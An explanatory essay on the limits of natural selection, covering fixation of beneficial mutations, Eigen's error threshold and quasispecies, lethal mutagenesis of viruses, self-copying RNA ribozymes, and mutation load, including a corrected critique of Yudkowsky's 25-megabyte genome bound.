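# How fast and how far natural selection can optimise: the error threshold, the speed limit and the design of intelligence

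## Natural selection in numbers

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Population genetics, the mathematical study of that process, took shape in the 1920s and early 1930s, mainly in the work of Ronald Fisher, J.B.S. Haldane and Sewall Wright. Its equations can be used to calculate how quickly a useful gene spreads, or how much copying error a species can tolerate. An optimiser is a process that reliably finds unusually good solutions among a great many possible ones, and a number of writers have concluded from such results that natural selection is a slow and weak one. Some go on to infer how hard it is to produce intelligence. Much of the mathematics is sound, but each result holds only under particular assumptions, and writers often cite a result about one kind of limit as evidence for another.

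### Variants, fitness and chance

An organism's genome is all of its DNA, a long sequence of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. A gene is a stretch of that sequence that has some effect on the organism. Individuals often carry different versions of the same gene, called variants or alleles. New variants arise by mutation, which is an error in copying DNA from parent to offspring. The mutation rate, μ, is the chance of such an error at one site in one generation, and in mammals it is roughly one in a hundred million.

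Sexual species also reshuffle their existing variants, a process called recombination. Each offspring receives a mixture of its parents' genes, so two useful mutations that arose in unrelated individuals can end up in the same descendant. Without recombination, two useful mutations can come together only if one arises in a descendant of an individual that already carried the other.

The fitness of a genotype (a particular combination of variants) is the expected number of surviving offspring per bearer. Relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average. If carriers of a variant leave on average 1.03 times as many offspring as non-carriers, the variant has a selection coefficient, s, of 0.03. A harmful variant has a negative s.

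The word "expect" matters in that definition because actual numbers of offspring vary widely around the average. The fittest animal in a herd may drown before it breeds. Genetic drift is the change in the frequency of variants caused by such accidents. It is smaller in larger populations, just as sampling error is smaller in larger opinion polls. In a population of n individuals, drift reduces the proportion of genes that still vary by 1/(2n) per generation in the long run. Fisher's first calculation gave half this rate because of an error, as Charlesworth (2022) recounts in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. At the correct rate, a population of 10,000 under drift alone would take about 14,000 generations to lose half of its variable genes.

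Real populations usually drift faster than idealised populations of the same size, for instance because a few males father most of the young. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

### One mutation, from a single copy

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) shows how slow selection is with the example of a mutation that appears in one member of a population of 100,000 and gives its carriers a 3% advantage. The arithmetic is simple if every individual carries one copy of the gene and the population stays the same size. An average individual then leaves one surviving offspring, and carriers leave an average of 1.03.

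The mutation usually then disappears. Each offspring in a large population has a tiny chance of coming from a particular parent, so Fisher saw that the number of offspring per parent should follow the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events. An individual with a 3% advantage, who expects 1.03 offspring, then has a chance of e^(−1.03), about 36%, of leaving none. This is barely lower than the 37% for a neutral variant, one with no effect on fitness. Any offspring face the same risk, so the chance that the mutation has been lost rises to 52% by the second generation and 82% by the tenth. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (2026) examines how a mutation could avoid this early loss by making the whole population grow as soon as it appears, but the boost has to be very large.

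Haldane calculated the chance that a new beneficial mutation escapes these losses. Let x be the chance that the descendants of a single copy eventually die out. This happens only if the line of every offspring dies out, so if the number of offspring is Poisson with mean 1 + s, x = e^((1+s)(x−1)). Let P = 1 − x be the chance of survival. Expanding the exponential for small s and P gives sP ≈ P²/2 to leading order, so P ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of reaching fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries it. Charlesworth points out that even with a 10% advantage, about 80% of new mutations are lost.

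Luck dominates only while the variant is rare. Each copy's line of descendants has about a 94% chance of dying out, but the chance that all fifty lines die out is only about 5%, and for a hundred lines it is about one in four hundred. Fifty copies is one carrier in two thousand, so the variant's survival is usually settled before anyone sampling the population would be likely to notice it.

The formula 2s omits population size, but a more general one, due to Motoo Kimura and set out in *fixation of new alleles*, includes it. For a variant that starts at frequency p in a population of N individuals with one gene copy each, the chance of fixation is (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). When s is zero this reduces to p, or 1/N for a single new copy, so in a population of 100,000 the mutation with the 3% advantage is about 6,000 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. A slightly harmful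 variant, with s = −0.001, has practically no chance of fixation at that size, but in a population of 1,000 it reaches fixation about a third as often as a neutral one. Selection overrides drift only when the absolute value of Ns is well above 1.

The rule of 2s also assumes that the population size is constant; the chance is lower in a shrinking population and higher in a growing one. It assumes that one copy of the variant is enough to produce the effect, which matters in species like humans that carry two copies of most genes. It also assumes that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with a variance of 1. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2021) gives a more general form, in which the chance is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If that variance is 4, the 6% becomes 1.5%.

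When a mutation becomes fixed, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, from about 1 to N at the start to about N to 1 when a single non-carrier remains. This growth by a factor of N² takes about ln(N²)/s generations, or 2 ln(N)/s, where ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, fixation takes 768 generations. The variant needs about 231 of these to go from one copy to 1% of the population, 306 to go from 1% to 99%, and 231 to replace the last 1% of the old variant.

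Population size has little effect on the fixation time, which grows only with the logarithm of population size. Yudkowsky gives 875 generations for a population of 500,000 with the same advantage. The time is inversely proportional to the selection coefficient, s, so cutting the advantage from 3% to 1% triples it. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, note that in simple models s therefore contains nearly all the information that the fixation time does, although the relation is more complicated when population size or the mating system varies.

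The figure of 768 generations is probably somewhat too high even under its own assumptions, because mutations that escape early loss are mostly ones that multiplied faster than average at the start. The derivation in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* allows for this. For large Ns it gives roughly 2(ln(2Ns) + 0.577)/s, or 618 generations here. In *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2020), Charlesworth found that individual cases can vary substantially around the mean even in very large populations, and that dominance (whether one copy of a variant has as much effect as two) matters surprisingly little.

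A larger omission is the wait for the right mutation to appear. At one copying error per hundred million bases, a given base mutates about once every 1,000 generations in a population of 100,000. It can change into any of three others, so if these are equally likely, a specified change appears about once every 3,000 generations. With a 6% chance of success each time, it must appear about 17 times on average before it spreads. That takes some 50,000 generations, compared with 768 for the spread itself. This estimate is for one change at a single base, but organisms can often solve a problem in more than one way. Human populations exposed to malaria, for example, acquired resistance through many different mutations, which Charlesworth cites as a case of chance deciding which useful mutation succeeds where. There is no wait if the useful variant is already present when conditions change.

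### The claim that evolution is slow

Some naturalists of the early twentieth century suspected that selection raised the frequency of useful variants too slowly to matter much in evolution. According to Roberts and Josephs, calculations like the ones above helped to answer them by showing that, although most beneficial mutations disappear, so many arise over such a long time that some succeed. At 25 years per generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, or 32 days for a microbe that divides once an hour. Yudkowsky offers the figure of 768 generations as a measure of selection's inefficiency, but similar calculations helped persuade biologists that selection was fast enough.

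In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George Williams argued that selection has narrow limits, mainly for reasons other than speed. He held that selection among variants works only through immediate differences between better and worse individuals within a population, and only where selection coefficients are in the right proportion to sampling error and the rate of random change. In his view, once organisms have reached a certain complexity, selection keeps them adapted and occasionally replaces one useful character with another, but does not produce the cumulative progress that many of his predecessors had imagined.

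Yudkowsky's version is more sweeping. "Evolutions are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how stupid they are", he writes. He uses the plural because each species evolves separately, so an improved snake venom does nothing for foxes. Besides the chance and time of fixation, he stresses adaptations whose parts depend on one another. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of variant A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, so B must in effect wait until A has spread. Any further part that needs B must then wait for B to spread. A human programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky concedes in his title that selection gets results, and he attributes them to the immense time available.

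This argument is worded more strongly than its figures justify. Yudkowsky, replying to a reader, described the figures as average cases, not bounds. They also apply to a single gene. A fixation time of 768 generations is compatible with many variants spreading at once, just as a factory that takes a month to build a car may still deliver a thousand cars a day. Whether the variants would interfere with one another is a separate problem. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) describes the traditional picture, in which beneficial mutations pass through a population one at a time, and models what happens when two overlap until recombination joins them on one chromosome.

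An actual bound needs a different unit, usually the bit. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one of the four bases at a site in the genome takes two bits. In a sequel, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the unit to selection. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, the number has halved three times, which he counts as three bits of selection. For mammals he puts the figure at about one bit per generation, shared among all the variants under selection in the species. Halving the number of offspring is different from halving the number of genomes that might be the right one, and the argument depends on how the two are connected. Yudkowsky calculated from the same premises that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes, but he disowned this result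 after his own simulation failed to reproduce it.

### Four separate questions

That sequel moves within a few paragraphs from how fast a species can acquire information to how much it can hold. *Stupidity of Evolution*, a short online reference entry by Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, similarly combines slow search with limited access to "the design space", the range of all possible organisms. "Evolution is slow" can answer at least four different questions.

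One question is how much genetic information selection can maintain. Copying errors damage working DNA in every generation, and selection has to remove the damage as fast as it arrives. Any such limit would apply to the total amount of information, however quickly a species gained it.

Another question is how fast selection can replace old variants with new ones across the whole genome. The fixation time does not determine this, because many replacements may happen at once. A limit would have to come from something that simultaneous replacements use up, and the obvious candidate is the supply of individuals that die or fail to breed.

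A population can replace genes without gaining information, so the rates of replacement and gain can differ. Drift continually fixes neutral variants, which add nothing to adaptation. A host and its parasite may also each replace genes rapidly for a million years and end up no better adapted than they began, because each change cancels the benefit of the other's last one.

Finally, selection works without foresight, which limits the designs it can reach. Extra time does not help if every route to a design leads through forms too unfit to survive. But if each small step increases fitness, even a population that gains very little in each generation can get there.

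## The error threshold: how long a sequence can be kept intact

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before copying errors build up faster than selection removes them. He was mainly interested in the origin of life, when the first self-copying molecules must have copied themselves badly. Eigen described his result as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate (Wilke 2005, *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*).

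### Eigen's derivation

Suppose that one sequence, called the master sequence, is L bases long and copies itself σ times as fast as any other. If the chance of an error is μ at each base, a copy of the master is perfect with probability Q = (1 − μ)^L. In the simplest version of the model, all mutants multiply at the same rate, however many errors they carry. This version also leaves out back mutation, in which an error turns a mutant into the master again.

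Let x be the master's share of the population. In one round of copying, the masters produce σx copies, of which a fraction Q are new masters, and the mutants produce 1 − x copies. If the size of the population stays constant, the master's share in the next round is

x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x).

The denominator is the average copying rate of the population. The master's share stops changing when that average equals σQ, which happens at x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). This is a positive number only if σQ is greater than 1. In other words, the master persists only if its advantage in speed outweighs the copies it loses to error. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin of Life* (2011) takes the same route to Eigen's formula for the maximum length. Taking logarithms of σ(1 − μ)^L > 1 gives, for small μ,

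L < ln(σ)/μ.

With a tenfold advantage (σ = 10) and one error per hundred bases, the limit is about 230 bases. With one error per 10,000 bases, it is about 23,000. Accuracy matters far more than the size of the advantage, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to 460 bases, the same gain as halving the error rate. At two bits per base, a sequence of 230 bases holds 460 bits, about as much as 58 characters of text at eight bits each.

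The error threshold for a sequence of a given length is the mutation rate at which σQ falls to 1. Above that rate, the master sequence is lost, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

### The cloud of mutants

The master falls into the minority well before its length reaches the threshold. With σ = 10 and μ = 0.01, it makes up 56% of the population if it is 50 bases long, 30% at 100 bases, 3.8% at 200 and about 0.01% at 229. The rest are its mutant descendants. Selection keeps removing them, while copying errors keep producing more. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster later named this stable mixture a quasispecies.

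Virologists took up the idea because RNA viruses copy themselves inaccurately and vary a great deal. Wilke shows that the equations are the same as those for mutation–selection balance, the much older idea that a harmful variant settles at the frequency where selection removes it as fast as mutation creates it. The theory therefore belongs to population genetics, although some virologists presented it as a rival. Eigen's contribution was to study many sites at once and at high mutation rates.

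Some experimental support for such a balance comes from Burch and Chao, who isolated an unusually fit specimen of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, and grew a new population from it under the same conditions as before. The new population's fitness fell back to the level of the culture the specimen came from. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), who describe the experiment in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, agree with Burch and Chao that the specimen was a rare top member of a quasispecies and that its descendants had rebuilt the usual mix of variants.

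Beyond the threshold, Eigen's equations predict that an infinite population spreads out over every possible sequence. No real population could do this, because a sequence of 230 bases has more than 10^138 possible versions. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (2011) therefore interprets the spreading as drift, in which the population wanders from one set of sequences to another and nothing holds it near the master. Back mutation would occasionally recreate the master, so its expected frequency never reaches zero, but for a long sequence this makes no practical difference.

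### Load, Muller's ratchet and extinction

Mutation can harm a population in other ways that are easily mistaken for an error catastrophe. The most common is mutation load, the fall in average fitness caused by recurring harmful mutations. If a master of 100 bases has σ = 10 and μ = 0.01, each copy contains one error on average. The average copying rate is then σQ, or 3.7, which is 63% below the master's rate of 10. The load is heavy, but the master still makes up 30% of the population and will do so indefinitely.

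According to Wilke, the load is in many cases about 1 − e^(−U), where U is the expected number of new harmful mutations per genome. This formula does not depend on how harmful each mutation is, but the error threshold does. If the master's advantage is only twofold, the limit at the same error rate falls to 69 bases, and the 100-base master disappears. Whether a large genome can bear its load is therefore a separate question from whether it is beyond an error threshold.

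Muller's ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller, is the chance loss of the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations. If an asexual population acquires an average of 0.1 harmful mutations per genome in each generation, and each lowers fitness by 1%, the share of individuals with no harmful mutation at equilibrium is e^(−0.1/0.01), or about one in 22,000. A population of 100,000 contains only four or five such individuals, and chance can easily eliminate them all in one generation. Without recombination or a rare back mutation, the mutation-free class cannot be restored, and the class with one mutation can then be lost in the same way. In a population of a billion, the best class has about 45,000 members and is much safer. Beyond the error threshold, by contrast, even an infinite population loses its master sequence, as happens with a master of 250 bases when σ = 10 and μ =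 0.01.

Extinction depends on the absolute number of offspring. In the model that Bull and colleagues use, the best genotype has three offspring and an inferior genotype has two, but mutation spoils twice as large a share of the best genotype's offspring. When the inferior genotype loses 25% of its offspring to mutation and the best loses 50%, both leave 1.5 intact offspring. This is the error threshold, because at any higher mutation rate the inferior genotype replaces the best one. The population is still growing by half in each generation at this point, and it dies out only when the inferior genotype loses more than 50% of its offspring. A population can also go extinct without an error threshold. If every mutation is lethal, no inferior genotype exists to take over, but a genotype with three offspring still goes extinct once mutation kills more than two thirds of them.

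### Other fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype, and is usually pictured as a terrain in which height stands for fitness. Eigen's formula assumes a single peak on a flat plain. Wilke complains that most theoretical literature studied only this landscape, and that readers then mistook its sharp threshold for a general prediction.

In some landscapes there is no threshold. Suppose each mutation cuts fitness by a further 10%, without limit. In an infinite population, the mutation-free share is then e^(−U/0.1). It is 37% when U is 0.1, 0.7% when U is 0.5 and 0.0045% when U is 1, but it never reaches zero. Eigen's landscape has a threshold because it has a plain, where heavily mutated sequences copy themselves just as well as lightly mutated ones and so can become numerous enough to displace the master.

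Wilke argues that no error threshold can exist where some genotypes are lethal, since dead mutants do not compete. He cites a proof by Wagner and Krall and concludes that viruses, which have many lethal mutants, cannot suffer an error catastrophe in Eigen's sense. This is too sweeping, because the example with three and two offspring has a threshold even though all mutants of the inferior genotype die. Bull and colleagues trace the difference to an assumption about mutation rates. The models that rule out a threshold when some genotypes are lethal assume that all genotypes lose the same share of offspring to mutation. If the best genotype loses a larger share than its rival, a threshold can exist even when some mutants are lethal.

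A landscape can also have several thresholds. Bull and colleagues modelled genomes with 40 sites, in which fitness fell in steps as mutations accumulated. As they raised the mutation rate, the population first lost the perfect genotype and settled on a level with 5 to 14 mutations, then moved to one with 15 to 31. It skipped the level with 1 to 4 mutations, whose small fitness advantage did not make up for its narrowness. In such a landscape, a population beyond the first threshold still keeps part of its information.

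The replacement of a fit but fragile genotype by a less fit, more robust one is called "survival of the flattest", because robust genotypes sit on broad, flat parts of the fitness landscape. It can happen in small populations. Wilke describes experiments by Comas and colleagues with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with errors. At high mutation rates, the flatter strain consistently beat the fitter one in populations of only 250, although more than 10^47 different programs were possible.

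Robustness can also protect a function. In Eigen's formula every base matters, but many changes to a real molecule leave it working. If a fraction λ of errors is harmless, the harmful error rate per base is μ(1 − λ), and the limit becomes

L < ln(σ)/(μ(1 − λ)).

With σ = 10 and μ = 0.01, the limit rises from 230 bases to 460 if half of all errors are harmless, and to 2,300 if nine tenths are. At these lengths, selection preserves a group of sequences that do the same job, though the particular sequence may change. The limit on the number of bases that matter hardly changes, so most of the extra length carries little information.

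*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (2014) examines this effect in RNA, a molecule similar to DNA whose strands fold into shapes. The calculations cover sequences up to 16 bases long that use only two of the four bases, so there are 65,536 possible sequences at the full length. Every sequence that folds into the favoured shape has high fitness, and all others have low fitness. Sequences with many neighbours of the same shape tolerate a higher error rate.

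The best-known estimate from real molecules is by Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005), who studied ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes. According to Bull and colleagues, the estimate implied that a primitive organism made of RNA could keep a substantially larger genome than researchers had thought, partly because so many changes to known ribozymes do no harm. These harmless changes raise the maximum length by different amounts in different ribozymes, and by very little in one where nearly every base matters.

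Recombination could raise the error threshold by bringing together undamaged parts of two genomes, but Bull and colleagues report that it can also lower the threshold. Near the threshold, almost all possible partners are mutants, so a master sequence that recombines will often have mutant offspring. They considered the effect of recombination on the threshold unresolved.

### Ribavirin and poliovirus

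The high error rates of RNA viruses suggested that a drug that raised them further might destroy the viruses, a treatment biologists call lethal mutagenesis. Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*, tested it with poliovirus and ribavirin, an antiviral drug. The virus's copying enzyme builds ribavirin into new RNA in place of a normal base, which causes errors at the next copying. They grew the virus in the presence of the drug, counted the mutations in the new genomes and measured how many of those genomes could still start an infection. A dose that increased mutagenesis 9.7-fold destroyed 99.3% of the genomes' infectivity after a single round of infection.

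Crotty and colleagues presented this as a direct demonstration of an error catastrophe, but a loss that large can occur without a threshold. If each new mutation independently had a 50% chance of disabling a genome, an average of ten new mutations per genome would cause it.

The experiment showed that mutagenesis disables genomes. This differs from an error catastrophe, in which inferior genotypes that survive mutation better replace the best one. Bull and colleagues suggested that an error catastrophe might appear as a change at a few sites across the whole population, or as the loss of the fitter of two competing strains. They wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated one in an experiment.

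Two years later Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007), in *Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses*, offered a separate theory. A virus is certain to die out if each of its genotypes produces, on average, less than one descendant that infects a new cell. Suppose an undamaged genome leads to 10 new infections and any harmful mutation prevents infection. The virus then dies out if 10e^(−U) is below 1, so U must exceed 2.3. If the immune system has already cut the 10 infections to 2, a U of 0.7 is enough. The algebra resembles Eigen's, which may have contributed to the confusion, but Eigen's σ compares the master with its mutants, whereas the 10 here is a number of new infections and depends on the virus's surroundings.

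On this account, the poliovirus result is good evidence for lethal mutagenesis but weak evidence for an error threshold. Even how the drug, ribavirin, works is not entirely clear. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* (2022) lists several other effects, including changes to the patient's immune response and interference with an enzyme in the host's cells. But one finding strongly suggests that errors matter in poliovirus. According to the virology blog post *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, a single change in the virus's copying enzyme makes copying more accurate and the virus resistant to the drug.

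Raising the mutation rate can also backfire. Researchers at the University of Texas made precise predictions of how T7, a virus that infects bacteria, would decline, then treated it with a mutagen. After 200 generations it was replicating 90% faster than its ancestors (The New York Times, 2010). Eigen's model could not have predicted this, because in it every mutation away from the master sequence is harmful, whereas a real virus also acquires useful ones. Several laboratories had driven viruses extinct with high doses of mutagen, but *Empirical Complexities in the Genetic Foundations of Lethal Mutagenesis* (Bull, Joyce and colleagues, 2013) identified only one study that had tested the genetic side of the theory.

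### Eigen's paradox and RNA that copies RNA

Cells today copy their DNA accurately using elaborate enzymes, which have long genes. Eigen's formula makes the origin of this arrangement hard to explain. Suppose that copying makes one error per hundred bases without a particular enzyme and one per thousand with it, and that the enzyme's gene is 1,000 bases long. With σ = 10, the longest sequence that can persist is 230 bases before the enzyme exists and 2,300 bases afterwards. The gene can therefore persist only if the enzyme it encodes already exists, a problem known as Eigen's paradox.

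Many researchers think that early life went through an RNA world, in which ribozymes copied RNA. Such a ribozyme would be its own gene, so its length can be compared directly with its copying accuracy. The copying ribozymes that researchers had built by the early 2020s were about 150 to 300 bases long and could not make a full copy of themselves.

In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for a shorter one. They began with trillions of random RNA sequences and repeatedly selected those that could extend another strand of RNA. After 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, they had QT45, a ribozyme of 45 bases. It works in partly frozen solution and adds bases three at a time, as ready-made triplets.

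Copying RNA takes two steps. The first makes a complementary strand, like a photographic negative, and the second copies that strand to restore the original. QT45 made its complementary strand from a mixture of all 64 possible triplets, with an accuracy of 94.1% per base. In a separate reaction, it copied the complementary strand to make itself, using a selected set of triplets and one six-base piece. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% after 72 days.

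Gianni and colleagues give the accuracies below for QT45 and for larger ribozymes. The last column applies Eigen's formula with σ = 10, assuming that every base matters.

| Ribozyme | Accuracy per base | Longest sequence it could maintain |
|---|---|---|
| QT45, copying its own sequence | 94.1% | 38 bases |
| QT45, making a 33-base ribozyme | 92.6% | 30 bases |
| 71-89, which adds single bases | 90.9% | 24 bases |
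| 5TU, which adds triplets | 89.5% | 21 bases |
| t5+1, a close relative of 5TU | 97.4% | 87 bases |

The figures come from different templates and conditions, and 5TU may have done badly because the solution was more alkaline than the one it evolved in. Even so, every ribozyme in the table is longer than the sequences it could maintain, though QT45 comes closest. At 94.1% accuracy, a 45-base master sequence needs an advantage of more than 15-fold over its mutants, but at 97.4% it would need only a 3.3-fold advantage. A ribozyme of 150 bases would need a 52-fold advantage even at the higher accuracy.

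These calculations treat errors as independent, which they were not. Independent errors at this rate would leave 6.5% of the complementary strands perfect, but Gianni and colleagues found 10.9%, presumably because one wrong triplet can introduce several errors at once. But QT45 gets little help from harmless mutations. The researchers measured the activity of all its single mutants and 98% of its double mutants, and most changes did harm, often much more than in 5TU. Shortening a ribozyme lowers the accuracy it needs, but can also leave it with fewer bases that can change without harm.

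Gianni and colleagues put these measurements into their own quasispecies model, which counts all working variants, not just the perfect sequence. Working variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population at the accuracies they observed for QT45, and about 12% at an accuracy of 97.4%. By that estimate, existing ribozymes are a few percentage points of accuracy away from a self-maintaining one, a much smaller gap than the paradox would lead one to expect.

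Slow copying is a more immediate obstacle than the error rate. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days under the standard reaction conditions, so roughly a third of it would break down in the 72 days needed to produce a yield of 0.2%. A population of such molecules would die out whatever its error rate. Szokoli and Hingey (2026) also point out that no RNA-copying ribozyme can yet copy itself from single bases.

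An RNA-copying ribozyme raises a further difficulty because it copies other molecules. A useless sequence that is easy to copy can therefore act as a parasite, benefiting from the ribozyme without contributing anything. The success of each sequence then depends on which others are present, and Wilke warns that conclusions from quasispecies theory do not apply when this happens. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026) presents a model in which ribozymes, their complementary strands and parasites sit on a grid. The cooperating ribozymes survive despite the parasites, but again only up to a certain error rate.

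## How much working DNA selection can maintain

A larger genome acquires more harmful mutations each generation, so more individuals have to die or fail to breed to remove them. No species can produce unlimited offspring, so there may be a limit to how much DNA selection can keep in working order, even when the mutation rate is well below any error threshold. Yudkowsky tried to calculate this limit for humans and got 25 megabytes, a figure he later abandoned. Biologists still use similar arguments to estimate how much of the human genome is functional.

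### Haldane's mutation load

In 1937, Haldane calculated how much harmful mutations lower a population's average fitness. At one site in an organism with a single copy of each gene, mutation produces a harmful variant at rate μ, and the variant lowers its carriers' fitness by a fraction s. If a share q of the population carries it, selection reduces that share by about sq per generation, while mutation adds about μ. The two balance when q = μ/s. The population's average fitness is then lower by q × s, which equals μ.

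The loss of average fitness does not depend on how harmful the variant is. Suppose the mutation rate μ is one in 100,000. A variant that halves fitness settles at one carrier in 50,000, and a variant that lowers fitness by 0.1% settles at one carrier in 100. Either way, average fitness falls by one part in 100,000. Muller later found the same principle independently, according to the editors' introduction in Haldane's *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990).

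If different sites affect fitness independently, their fitnesses multiply, so average fitness with L sites is (1 − μ)^L, or about e^(−μL). Since μL is U, the expected number of new harmful mutations per birth, average fitness is e^(−U) times that of an individual with no harmful mutations, and the load is 1 − e^(−U). In species with two copies of each gene, the same formula holds if one harmful copy is enough to do damage and U counts mutations in both copies. If the damage requires two harmful copies, each death removes both, and the average is e^(−U/2).

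Biologists sum up this result as "one mutation, one death", where a failure to breed also counts as a death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 passes through about 10,000 carriers before it causes the death that removes it. According to a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, this means that if glasses make short sight less dangerous, more people become short-sighted, until the total harm returns to its previous level.

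The rule is accurate only when U is small. If U is 2, average fitness is e^(−2), or 0.135, so mutations eliminate 86% of offspring. Each birth brings two new mutations but only 0.86 deaths, because the risks from different mutations overlap. A couple would need about 15 children to leave two survivors, even if harmful mutations were the only cause of death. Muller feared what such a burden would do to humanity, and *Caution, Overload* (Teicher 2018) traces the modern worry about "genetic load" to a paper Muller published in 1950.

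### The 25-megabyte calculation

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky estimates that selection among mammals amounts to about one bit per generation, or the loss of half the young. By the rule of one mutation, one death, every meaningful base takes the same amount of selection to maintain, however important its job. If one bit of selection can remove about one new mutation, and copying errors hit one base in 10^8, the genome can contain at most 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

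The least rigorous step is assuming that one bit of selection removes one mutation, but Haldane's formula gives a similar limit. If half the offspring survive, e^(−U) is 1/2 and U is 0.69, which allows 69 million bases at an error rate μ of 10^−8. If two out of 16 survive, U is 2.08 and the limit is 208 million bases. In general, with F births for each survivor, the limit is ln(F)/μ, which is the same condition as for lethal mutagenesis in viruses.

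Yudkowsky concluded from the limit of 100 million bases that nearly all the human DNA that looked like junk had to be junk, because the genome has about 3 billion bases. The Human Genome Project's count of some 25,000 genes seemed to confirm this, since that many genes would easily fit into 100 million bases. He also thought that animals had reached the limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and that evolution had since replaced old complexity with new without increasing the total.

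Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument. Each pair of parents had four children, who inherited a random mixture of their parents' genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. At an error rate of 10% per base, he expected selection to maintain 10 working bases, but it maintained about 20. The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried 12 error rates between 3% and 14%, with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 bases. The number of working bases was proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the error rate, rather than to 1/μ as Yudkowsky had argued. At an error rate of 0.5%, the population kept about 947 of its 1,000 bases working, compared with the limit of about 200 implied by his argument.

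When another reader removed sex from the program, the population maintained 6, 12 to 13, and 27 bases at error rates of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The formula ln(2)/μ gives 7, 14 and 28, so the original argument is about right for organisms that do not recombine their genes.

Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept other authors' premise of roughly one bit per generation and Williams's view that mammals had long since stopped gaining complexity. He also thought it odd that a genome with 3 billion meaningful bases would have fewer than 25,000 genes. The low gene count is weak evidence against that many meaningful bases, because DNA that codes for no protein can still control when and where genes are active. But as the LessWrong summary points out, the failure of the bound does not show that the human genome holds more than 25 megabytes of information.

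### One death, many mutations

The mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Suppose individuals carry n harmful mutations on average. If each mutation is rare and recombination shuffles them freely, the number per individual follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of √n. Now suppose only the half of the population with the fewest mutations breeds. Selection with a cut-off like this is called truncation selection. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of either half is about 0.8 standard deviations from the overall average, so the individuals that breed carry about 0.8√n fewer mutations than the population average.

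Each human carries on the order of 1,000 harmful mutations, according to *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*. The standard deviation is about 32, so the half of the population with fewer mutations would carry about 975 each and the other half about 1,025. Removing the half with more mutations would lower the average by about 25 in one generation. Under the rule of one mutation, one death, the expected reduction would be about half a mutation per individual.

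The number of mutations stops growing when selection removes as many as arise, which happens when U = 0.8√n, or n ≈ 1.6U². Since U = μL, the share of bases that are defective, n/L, is about 1.6μ²L. Keeping that share below some tolerable level c therefore requires

L < 0.64c/μ².

This is the inverse-square law that Wei Dai found. For his run with 1,000 bases and an error rate of 0.5%, U is 5 and the formula predicts 39 defective bases, but he found 53. The prediction is a little low because one round of mating does not fully restore the variation that selection removes.

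With an error rate of 10^−8, selection could maintain far more working DNA than any real genome contains. If all 6 billion bases in a person's two copies of the genome mattered, each child would have 60 new harmful mutations. Truncation selection would hold the total at about 5,600 per person, or fewer than one base in a million.

Sex makes this possible by renewing the differences between individuals. In an asexual population, the offspring of the least damaged individuals inherit all their parents' mutations and add new ones. After a few rounds of selection, everyone descends from the same few ancestors, and selection can act on little except the newest mutations. Recombination produces some children with fewer mutations than either parent and some with more, without lowering the average number. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the physicist David MacKay had already derived the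 inverse-square law from this difference between sexual and asexual reproduction.

### Selection in nature

No wild animal breeds or dies strictly according to how many mutations it has. Many die by accident, and *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) reviews models in which chance affects the number of offspring more than genetic fitness does. This randomness weakens truncation selection but doesn't make it useless. If harmful mutations accounted for only 1% of the variance in whatever determines which animals breed, the amount removed would fall tenfold, to 2.5 mutations per generation in a population with 1,000 each, which is still five times what the simple rule suggests.

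Competition for mates may bring real selection closer to the ideal. If many mutations each make a male slightly less vigorous, his failure to mate removes many of them at once, without necessarily reducing the number of young born. *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* reports such an effect in flour beetles, based on counts of probably harmful variants in each animal.

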